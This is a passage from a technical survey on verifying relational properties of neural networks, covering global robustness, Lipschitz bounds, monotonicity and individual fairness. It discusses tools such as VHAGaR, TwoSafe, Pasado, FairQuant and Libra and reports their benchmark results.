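Network sizes are hard to compare across papers because "global" regions vary widely. SABRE, the 2026 verifier that splits on differences between runs, was tested on images only within boxes that extend at most 12/256 from one image. Larger regions make more ReLUs unstable. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* reports that, in one set of SABRE's tests, perturbing every input instead of an eighth of them raised the average number of unstable ReLUs from 17 to 406 out of 2,068.

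### Inputs near a class boundary

If global robustness requires nearby inputs to get the same class, it needs an exception, because inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close. Without one, every classifier that uses more than one class would fail. Verifiers therefore check the requirement only for inputs that the network classifies with enough confidence.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, measure confidence as a margin, the amount by which the winning class's score exceeds the next highest. Their tool, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest margin at which no allowed perturbation changes the class. It encodes two copies of the network in a mixed-integer program, with constraints linking their hidden neurons. For example, if the perturbation blackens one pixel, any first-layer neuron that doesn't depend on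 that pixel has the same value in both copies, so the copies can share one integer variable for that neuron. VHAGaR can stop at any time and return lower and upper bounds on the smallest margin.

On an MNIST network with 2,077 neurons, VHAGaR found in about five minutes that changes of up to 0.05 per pixel are harmless once the margin exceeds 25% of the largest margin the network can produce. Margins for images in the dataset reach 42% of that maximum, so the guarantee covers some of them. A network with 550 neurons was harder, and after three hours VHAGaR had only placed the threshold between 23% and 44%.

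A guarantee of this kind can be true but useless if no real input reaches its threshold. For a fully connected network trained on simulated attacks, VHAGaR computed a threshold of about 80% of the largest margin for changes of up to 0.1, but no image in the dataset got above 73%.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use softmax confidence instead. If the network classifies an input with confidence above a threshold τ, every input within ε of it must get the same class. They check this property on a product network with Marabou, a complete verifier.

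Marabou can't represent softmax, so Athavale and colleagues approximate the confidence from the top score's lead over the runner-up. As in VeryDiff, this is exact only for two classes. With more classes, ignoring the other scores causes an error of up to about 17 percentage points for three classes, 33 for five and 50 for ten. To certify a threshold of 90%, the verifier must run with a threshold lower by that error, which for ten classes is about 40%. The soundness proof requires a confidence above 50% in the approximated network, so ten classes are ruled out. Athavale and colleagues say the method is limited to networks with two to five outputs.

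The tested networks had up to 50 neurons. On a credit-risk network, the verifier found counterexamples for thresholds below 0.7. A binary search took 45 seconds to find that the network is robust for thresholds of 0.75 and above.

### One-sided and two-sided confidence

TwoSafe, which Athavale and colleagues presented in 2026, can check this condition and a weaker one. They call the 2024 condition asymmetric because it requires confidence on only one of the two inputs. Their new, symmetric condition requires both inputs to get the same class only if the network is confident on both. It allows a perturbation to turn a confident "dog" into a hesitant "cat", which is reasonable if people review or reject all hesitant predictions.

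For example, suppose a classifier with one input x scores class A as x and class B as 0. It reaches 75% confidence in A when x is at least ln 3, or about 1.1, and 75% confidence in B when x is at most about −1.1. Inputs confidently assigned to different classes are at least about 2.2 apart, so the symmetric condition holds for ε = 1.5 and τ = 0.75. The asymmetric condition fails because the network confidently assigns 1.2 to A but assigns −0.3, which is 1.5 away, to B.

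Separate analysis can prove almost nothing here, even with exact bounds, because it must assume that any output of one run can occur with any output of the other. It can prove the symmetric condition only if at most one class ever reaches τ, and the asymmetric condition only if no input reaches τ or the network always predicts the same class.

### Halo zonotopes

TwoSafe builds on VeryDiff, which uses differential zonotopes to compare two networks on the same input. Global robustness compares one network on two different inputs, and the obvious ways to adapt the zonotopes fail. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, and the two runs' inputs may differ by at most ε = 0.1. If both runs share one noise symbol for the input, their inputs are always equal, so the analysis misses every pair of different inputs. If they use separate symbols, the inputs can differ by up to 1. Sharing one symbol and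 adding a small extra one to the second run lets that run's input range from −0.1 to 1.1, which extends beyond the allowed region.

TwoSafe divides the perturbation between the runs. For an input with centre c and half-width r, the two runs receive

x = c + (r − ε/2)η + (ε/2)η′,

y = c + (r − ε/2)η + (ε/2)η″.

The shared symbol η moves both inputs across the region together, while η′ and η″ shift each input separately by up to ε/2. This surrounds every shared point with a small halo of possible inputs, hence the name "differential halo zonotope". The difference x − y is (ε/2)(η′ − η″), which ranges from −ε to ε. Athavale and colleagues proved that these forms contain exactly the pairs of inputs in the region that differ by at most ε.

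The analysis then follows VeryDiff's rules, with the same weights in both runs. For the small network from the start of the section, this gives the 3ε bound in the table.

At the output, TwoSafe uses a linear program for each pair of different classes. The program checks whether one run could choose the first class and the other run the second, with the leads that the confidence thresholds require, while staying within the bounds on the difference between the runs. If this is impossible for every pair, the network is robust. TwoSafe uses the same lead of ln(τ/(1 − τ)) as VeryDiff, so its error doesn't grow with the number of classes the way the 2024 approximation's does.

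If the bounds are too loose, TwoSafe splits the problem by halving the range of a noise symbol. For ε = 0.1, halving the range of η gives inputs from 0 to 0.55 in one subproblem and from 0.45 to 1 in the other. Because these ranges overlap, every pair of nearby inputs is together in at least one subproblem. Cutting the input region in half at 0.5 would separate pairs such as 0.49 and 0.51.

Athavale and colleagues used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the input encoding is exact and that splitting loses no pairs. They proved by hand that the linear program and the whole algorithm are sound. The Isabelle proofs cover the mathematics but not TwoSafe's code or the commercial solver it calls.

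### What TwoSafe could prove

The four case studies are:

- **Law**, which predicts whether a student will pass the bar exam, with 4 inputs and 7 hidden neurons;
- **LHC**, the particle classifier from CERN, with 16 inputs and two layers of 40 ReLUs;
- **ACAS Xu**, with 5 inputs and six layers of 50 ReLUs;
- **HAR**, which recognises activities from phone sensors, with 561 inputs and 500 ReLUs in one layer.

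Each problem had a time limit of two hours. These are some of the results:

| Network | ε | τ | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.1 | 0.6 | proved, 1.5 s | proved, 2.0 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.7 | timeout | timeout |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.8 | timeout | proved, 58 s |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9 | proved, 0.7 s | proved, 38 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.6 | timeout | proved, 6,914 s |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7 | proved, 6,742 s | proved, 6,355 s |
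| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.99 | proved, 182 s | proved, 146 s |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6 | proved, 1.4 s | proved, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.6 | out of memory | counterexample, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.8 | timeout | timeout |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.9 | timeout | proved, 11 s |
| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | proved, 2.5 s | proved, 7.2 s |

The 2024 verifier proved the Law properties in about two seconds but ran out of memory on every HAR problem. On LHC it either timed out or returned false counterexamples.

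Any counterexample to the symmetric condition also violates the asymmetric one. The asymmetric property is therefore false for HAR at ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.6, although TwoSafe ran out of memory before showing this. A proof of the asymmetric condition also proves the symmetric one, so trying the stronger, asymmetric condition first can be quicker on HAR and LHC.

TwoSafe proved the HAR properties without any splits, even though HAR has by far the most inputs. The HAR network's single hidden layer and a training method that pushes many weights towards zero probably both help. ACAS Xu has only five inputs but six hidden layers, and the symmetric proofs took between 2,838 and 168,798 splits.

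The ACAS Xu results are also the weakest global guarantees. Three of the five inputs vary by only 0.05 to 0.08 on a normalised scale, so the region covers only a small part of the input space. Athavale and colleagues found no input in that region that reaches the required confidence, though they checked only the centres of the zonotopes. If no such input exists, the property holds trivially. The same check found confident inputs on the other three networks.

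The 2024 verifier, which uses a softmax-based definition of global robustness, was limited to 15 ReLUs. This has been described as the limit of earlier work on global robustness, but VHAGaR had already handled 2,077 neurons using score margins, and Wang and colleagues had handled 5,824 using output differences.

### Lipschitz bounds

A different approach bounds how quickly the output can change with the input. A function has Lipschitz constant K if its outputs never differ by more than K times the distance between its inputs. Any two inputs within ε of each other, anywhere in the input space, then have outputs within Kε of each other.

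Bounding the derivative proves a relational property by analysing one run at a time. The derivative at an input describes how the output changes for nearby inputs. If the region is a box, the straight line between any two points in it stays inside the box, so a bound on the derivative throughout the box limits how much the outputs at those points can differ.

A ReLU has no derivative at 0. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) describes the standard remedy, the Clarke sub-gradient, which includes every average of the derivatives found arbitrarily close to the point. For a ReLU at 0, it contains every slope from 0 to 1.

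In the small network, let s be the slope of the unstable unit. The output's derivatives with respect to x₁ and x₂ are 1 + s and 1 − s. Their absolute values add up to 2 for every s between 0 and 1, so the output changes by at most 2ε. This bound is exact and tighter than the 3ε from difference tracking. Separate analysis therefore loses no precision here when applied to the derivatives, although it gave a bound that did not depend on ε when applied to the outputs.

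The result depends on how precisely we bound the derivatives. If we give each one its own interval, 1 to 2 and 0 to 1, we get 3ε. Multiplying one constant per layer takes even less computation but gives 4ε. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) criticises such products for ignoring how the ReLUs and the affine layers interact. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) instead bounds the derivatives of the whole network with linear bounds like CROWN's, then tightens them by branch and bound. Exact methods exist, but *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks* (2020) cites earlier proofs that estimating the constant is computationally hard.

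Many of these products use spectral norms, which are defined using Euclidean distance. If 561 inputs each change by ε, the Euclidean distance is almost 24ε, so converting to the distance used in this section can weaken the bound considerably.

Even the exact Lipschitz constant can give a loose bound when ε is large, because the steepest slope may apply only over a short distance. The function max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.01) rises from 0 to 0.01 with slope 1 and is flat everywhere else. For ε = 0.1, its Lipschitz constant gives a bound of 0.1, while the true maximum difference is 0.01. Exact separate analysis of the outputs also gives 0.01.

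Lipschitz bounds combine easily with confidence margins. If K bounds the slope of the margin between the winning class and every other class, any input with a margin above Kε keeps its class under perturbations of size up to ε. A smaller K therefore extends the guarantee to more inputs, and engineers can train a network to have one. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026) does this by estimating each layer's spectral norm during training and adding a penalty on K to the loss. It uses this training alongside bound propagation, which can certify a network but can't make it more robust.

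The training method comes from *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), which argues that a constant for the whole space need not be much worse than separate constants for small regions. The paper proves that if local constants can certify a network at some set of points, there is a network that a single global constant can certify at the same points. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find it.

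## Monotonicity and fairness, where one run at a time can suffice

Monotonicity can be restated exactly as a property of single runs by using derivatives instead of outputs, as Lipschitz bounds do. Individual fairness requires that changing a protected attribute, such as a person's sex or race, never changes the decision. It can also be restated as a property of single runs, but checking that property takes much more computation.

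### Pairs in the same cell

Suppose a verifier tries to prove that raising one feature never lowers the output, and it bounds the outputs before and after the increase separately. Both inputs range over the same region, so both outputs get the same lower bound m and upper bound M. The proof succeeds only if the lower bound after the increase is at least the upper bound before it, so m ≥ M. Even a verifier that computes exact bounds can therefore prove monotonicity this way only if the output is constant over the region.

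Cutting the input space into cells helped with global robustness, but it isn't enough to prove monotonicity. In the small network from the first section, the output is 2x₁ when x₂ is 0. If we cut the range of x₁ into ten cells, the output lies between 0 and 0.2 in the first, between 0.2 and 0.4 in the second, and so on. Exact bounds prove the right order for any two inputs in different cells. Two inputs in the same cell share their bounds, so the verifier can't rule out a fall of up to 0.2. With a thousand cells this shrinks to 0.002, but no number of cells brings it to 0.

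The pairs within a cell are also the only ones that need checking. Raising a feature moves the input through the cells in order, so if the output never falls within any cell, it never falls at all.

### The sign of the derivative

*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) starts from the standard fact that a differentiable function is monotone in a feature if and only if its derivative with respect to that feature is never negative. The derivative at an input depends on that input alone, so this condition can be checked one run at a time without losing any link between runs.

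A ReLU network is continuous and piecewise linear, so we can check monotonicity using only the slope of each piece. *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) checks the pieces one by one and can also report where monotonicity fails.

A single pass over the network is often enough. Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, use a small hiring network with the output

0.2 max(0, 2a + 0.5g + 1.2e) − max(0, −0.2a + 0.7g + 0.4e),

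where a is an interview score from 1 to 5, g is 0 for women and 1 for men, and e is experience from 0 to 5 years. The network recommends hiring if the output is positive. The first unit is always on. The second is unstable, so its slope s can be anything from 0 to 1. Multiplying the weights along each path gives these derivatives:

- for the interview score, 0.4 + 0.2s, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6;
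- for experience, 0.24 − 0.4s, which lies between −0.16 and 0.24.

The first range proves that a better interview never lowers the output. The second range is inconclusive, but the network is not monotone in experience. For a woman with an interview score of 1, the output falls from 0.12 with three years of experience to −0.2 with five.

Bounding each slope separately can still cause approximation loss. For example, the derivative of max(0, x + 0.1) − 0.5 max(0, x) is never negative for x between −1 and 1, because the second unit is on only when the first is too. If each slope is instead allowed to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the other, the lower bound on the derivative is −0.5.

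Liu and colleagues avoid this loss with a mixed-integer program. For a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit has a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off. The derivative is the sum of the weight products for the units that are on, and the solver minimises it over all inputs. The network is monotone if the minimum is at least 0. At the exact point where a unit switches, the program may treat it as either on or off, so it can reject a monotone network in which two units switch at the same input. The method analyses one run, but it needs a solver as well as a bounding pass. With 100 hidden units, it took under four seconds on a 48-core machine.

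Deeper networks would need too many integer variables, so Liu and colleagues cut them into two-layer blocks and check that each block is monotone. Passing this check is sufficient but not necessary for the whole network to be monotone. If one block computes −x and the next negates the result, the network computes x and is monotone, although neither block is.

They get around this by training the blocks to be monotone. The training loss penalises negative derivatives at 1,024 random inputs per step, and if verification fails, they multiply the penalty by ten and train again. The guarantee didn't reduce accuracy in their tests. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records used to predict reoffending, their network reached 68.8%, compared with 67.3% for a network of the same size made monotone by keeping all its weights non-negative.

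Monotonicity also makes single-run verification easier. If a function is increasing in every input, its minimum and maximum over a box are at the lowest and highest corners, so two evaluations give its exact range. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) pursues a more general version of this idea.

### Derivatives of smooth networks

The slope of a tanh unit varies continuously with its input x, with no separate on and off states. By the chain rule, the unit's contribution to the derivative is the slope of tanh at x times the derivative of x. A verifier that bounds these two factors separately and then multiplies the bounds ignores the dependence between them, which can lose precision. Laurel, Qian and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Precise Static Analyzers for Automatic Differentiation*, point out that computing derivatives can take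 two to five times as many nonlinear operations as computing the function, so these losses build up quickly.

Laurel and colleagues' tool, Pasado, bounds the whole product at once. It evaluates the product at sample points, fits a plane to the results by linear regression, and calculates the largest gap between the plane and the true expression. It then widens the plane by that gap to get a sound enclosure. DeepZ encloses a ReLU in much the same way, but Pasado works on derivatives and can use zonotopes, intervals or both. On the largest convolutional network they tested, Pasado's bounds on the local Lipschitz constant were up to 2,750 times tighter than those from an earlier zonotope analysis of derivatives.

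### Derivative bounds against difference tracking

DiffPoly, RaVeN's domain for bounding differences between runs, can also prove monotonicity. If the interview score in the hiring network rises by d, the first hidden unit rises by 2d and the second falls by between 0 and 0.2d. The output therefore rises by between 0.4d and 0.6d, the earlier derivative range multiplied by d.

Banerjee and colleagues compared both approaches on very small networks. In each test, one feature varied by up to ε around its value in a data point while all the others stayed fixed. They ran Pasado on a tanh network with 980 parameters, trained on the Adult census dataset, and Liu and colleagues' method on a ReLU network with 312 parameters, trained on Boston house prices:

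| Test | Derivative method | RaVeN | DiffPoly alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, small ε: features proved | 94% | 92% | about the same as Pasado |
| Adult, ε = 4: features proved | 2% | 66% | not stated |
| Adult: average time | 36.70 s | 4.23 s | 0.87 s |
| Boston, ε = 10, 20, 30: cases proved, of 98 | 98, 98, 98 | not run | 96, 95, 95 |
| Boston: average time | 0.25 s | not run | 0.02 s |

On Boston Housing, the single-run method proved all 98 cases. The property therefore holds in the two or three that DiffPoly missed, and DiffPoly failed on them only because of approximation loss.

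RaVeN's large lead on Adult at ε = 4 is harder to interpret because Banerjee and colleagues split the region ten times for RaVeN and DiffPoly but mention no splitting for Pasado. Splitting would help Pasado too, since a derivative that is non-negative in every part of the region is non-negative throughout it. But it would also multiply Pasado's running time, which is already almost nine times RaVeN's. The result therefore shows that RaVeN was the better tool at that ε, but not that two runs contain information the derivative lacks.

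These tests also check much less than monotonicity over the whole input space. Liu and colleagues found a person for whom a COMPAS network's output was monotone in each relevant feature alone but rose when several of those features were lowered together. Checks that vary one feature around a data point can miss such violations.

Banerjee and colleagues write that the complete verifiers MNBaB and α,β-CROWN cannot verify monotonicity. This is true of the way they used the tools, which was to bound outputs. However, the 2022 method for local Lipschitz constants from the previous section already applies CROWN-style bounds and branch and bound to derivatives.

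### Fairness and cells

The derivative is of little use for checking individual fairness, because the output score may change as long as the decision doesn't. In the hiring network, a woman with an interview score of 5 and five years of experience gets an output score of 2.2, and a man with the same record gets 1.6, but the network recommends hiring both.

If a verifier bounds each group separately over the whole input space, it can prove fairness only if everybody gets the same decision. Cutting the space into cells restores part of the input link. This works much better than it did for monotonicity because a decision is one of a few classes, so a single-run verifier can often prove that every woman and every man in a cell gets the same one. If the cuts never divide the protected attribute, both members of a pair always fall in the same cell, so the cells don't need to overlap as they did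 for global robustness.

FairQuant, Kim and colleagues' tool, works this way. On the whole hiring network, it bounds the output between −0.2 and 2.64 for women and between −0.8 and 2.37 for men, which is too wide to decide fairness. It then splits on the interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, both lower bounds are at least 1, so the network recommends hiring everyone with those scores, and these 12 of the 30 possible pairs are fair. A further split decides whether the 6 pairs with a score of 3 are fair.

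With so few inputs, we can check every pair by hand. The network treats 24 of the 30 pairs equally. In the other six, it recommends hiring the woman and rejecting the man with the same record. (An output of exactly 0 counts as a rejection.)

FairQuant reports the share of the input space that it has proved fair, which is a lower bound on the true share. Kim and colleagues tested it on networks for bank marketing, credit risk, income and reoffending. FairQuant often finished within seconds, while an earlier tool, Fairify, often ran for 30 minutes and certified little or nothing. Fairify passes an exact description of the network to a logic solver, and in their tests it could certify only networks with up to 100 neurons.

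The same-cell problem hasn't gone away entirely. Suppose a network ignores sex and hires everyone with a score above 2.5, where scores can take any value. The network is fair, but the cell that contains 2.5 includes both hired and rejected applicants, however small it is, so separate bounds can never prove fairness there.

### Keeping track of the inputs

Urban, Christakis and colleagues (2019) solved this problem in *Perfectly Parallel Fairness Certification of Neural Networks* with a tool called Libra. For each class, Libra finds the set of inputs that receive it and removes the protected attribute from the set's description. The network is fair if and only if the resulting sets don't overlap. In the last example, the sets are "score up to 2.5" and "score above 2.5", which don't overlap, so the network is proved fair on both sides of the boundary.

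Each set describes single runs, so no step analyses two runs together. Libra can still apply the link between the runs at the end because, unlike ordinary separate analysis, it keeps track of which inputs produce each output.

Urban and colleagues give the example of a network that denies credit only to people over 60 who request more than 10,000. If age is ignored, the denied requests are those above 10,000, while approved requests can be for any amount. The two sets overlap above 10,000, so the network is biased by age for those requests and fair for the rest.

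The sets have to be exact, or they would overlap near every decision boundary. A set may consist of a separate polyhedron for each activation pattern, which is a list of which ReLUs are on and which are off. The number of patterns can grow exponentially, so Libra limits the work by first running a fast single-run analysis, such as DeepPoly, on cells of the input space:

- If only one class is reachable in the cell, the cell is fair and needs no more work.
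- If at most U ReLUs are unstable, Libra works backwards from each class and finds the exact sets. Cells with compatible patterns share this computation.
- Otherwise, Libra halves the cell along an unprotected input. Once the sides reach a minimum length L, it sets the cell aside as undecided.

Urban and colleagues trained networks with 23 inputs to predict income from census data, and checked them for bias by gender over the whole input space. The table gives the best coverage, meaning the largest share of the space that Libra could decide as fair or biased, for L = 0.5 and a limit of 13 hours:

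| Hidden units | Layers | Best coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 100% | 56 min |
| 12 | 4 | 99.1% | 1 h 14 min |
| 20 | 4 | 89.3% | over 13 h |
| 40 | 4 | 37.2% | 11 h 32 min |
| 45 | 9 | 49.6% | 3 h 23 min |

Smaller cells increase coverage. With L = 0.25, coverage reached 99.9% after an hour and a half for a network with 20 hidden units, but it was only 61% for 80 units and 24% for 320, and Libra ran out of time with 1,280. When Urban and colleagues restricted the question to white private-sector employees aged up to about 53, about 1% of the input space, Libra covered 98.7% of that part even for the 1,280-unit network.

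On the 320-unit network, Libra got its best results without the exact backward analysis. In every cell it covered, only one class was reachable, so ordinary single-run bounds were enough.

Libra also measures how much of the input space is biased. Urban and colleagues trained some credit-scoring networks on data they had made fair with respect to age, and others on data with added bias against people aged 60 and over who requested more than 1,000 euros. For requests above that amount, the median share of the input space with age bias was 23.4% for the networks trained on biased data and about 6.7% for those trained on fair data, so fair training data did not guarantee a fair network.

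### Fairness tools since 2025

Recent work goes beyond a yes-or-no proof. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) searches a network's execution paths for unfair pairs. Finding none proves the network fair if the search covers every path with an exact encoding, but the paper acknowledges that the method does not yet scale well. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) criticises tools such as Fairify for treating all counterexamples alike, and looks for groups that reveal systematic discrimination. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) points out that verification doesn't make an unfair network fairer. Its training method starts from a network already proved fair and aims to preserve that fairness.

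### What restating a property costs

The restatement that takes the least computation fixes one of the runs. If we ask only whether a particular applicant would get the same decision with a different protected attribute, the first decision is known and only the second run needs analysis. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* describes a verifier, LCIFR, that similarly treats fairness as a local property, equivalent to robustness under a suitable measure of distance. However, each proof covers only the neighbourhood of one person.

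A derivative restatement covers the whole region, but it works only for properties that build up over small steps. Monotonicity qualifies because a large rise in a feature is a series of small ones. The method doesn't work for resistance to universal perturbations, where the two images stay a fixed distance apart and the slope at either image can't be used to determine whether one perturbation fools the network on both. Nor do separate derivatives prove that two networks are equivalent. The slope of the difference between their outputs depends on both networks' slopes at the same input, and bounding each slope separately again ignores that they share an input.

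Libra's approach could also extend to universal perturbations. A verifier could find the exact set of perturbations that fool the network on each image, then check whether all the sets share a perturbation. The two-input example did this by hand, with two triangles that didn't overlap. But an image classifier has hundreds of inputs and thousands of ReLUs, so each set could consist of an enormous number of polyhedra. Libra already had difficulty covering the whole input space for networks with 23 inputs and 40 hidden units.
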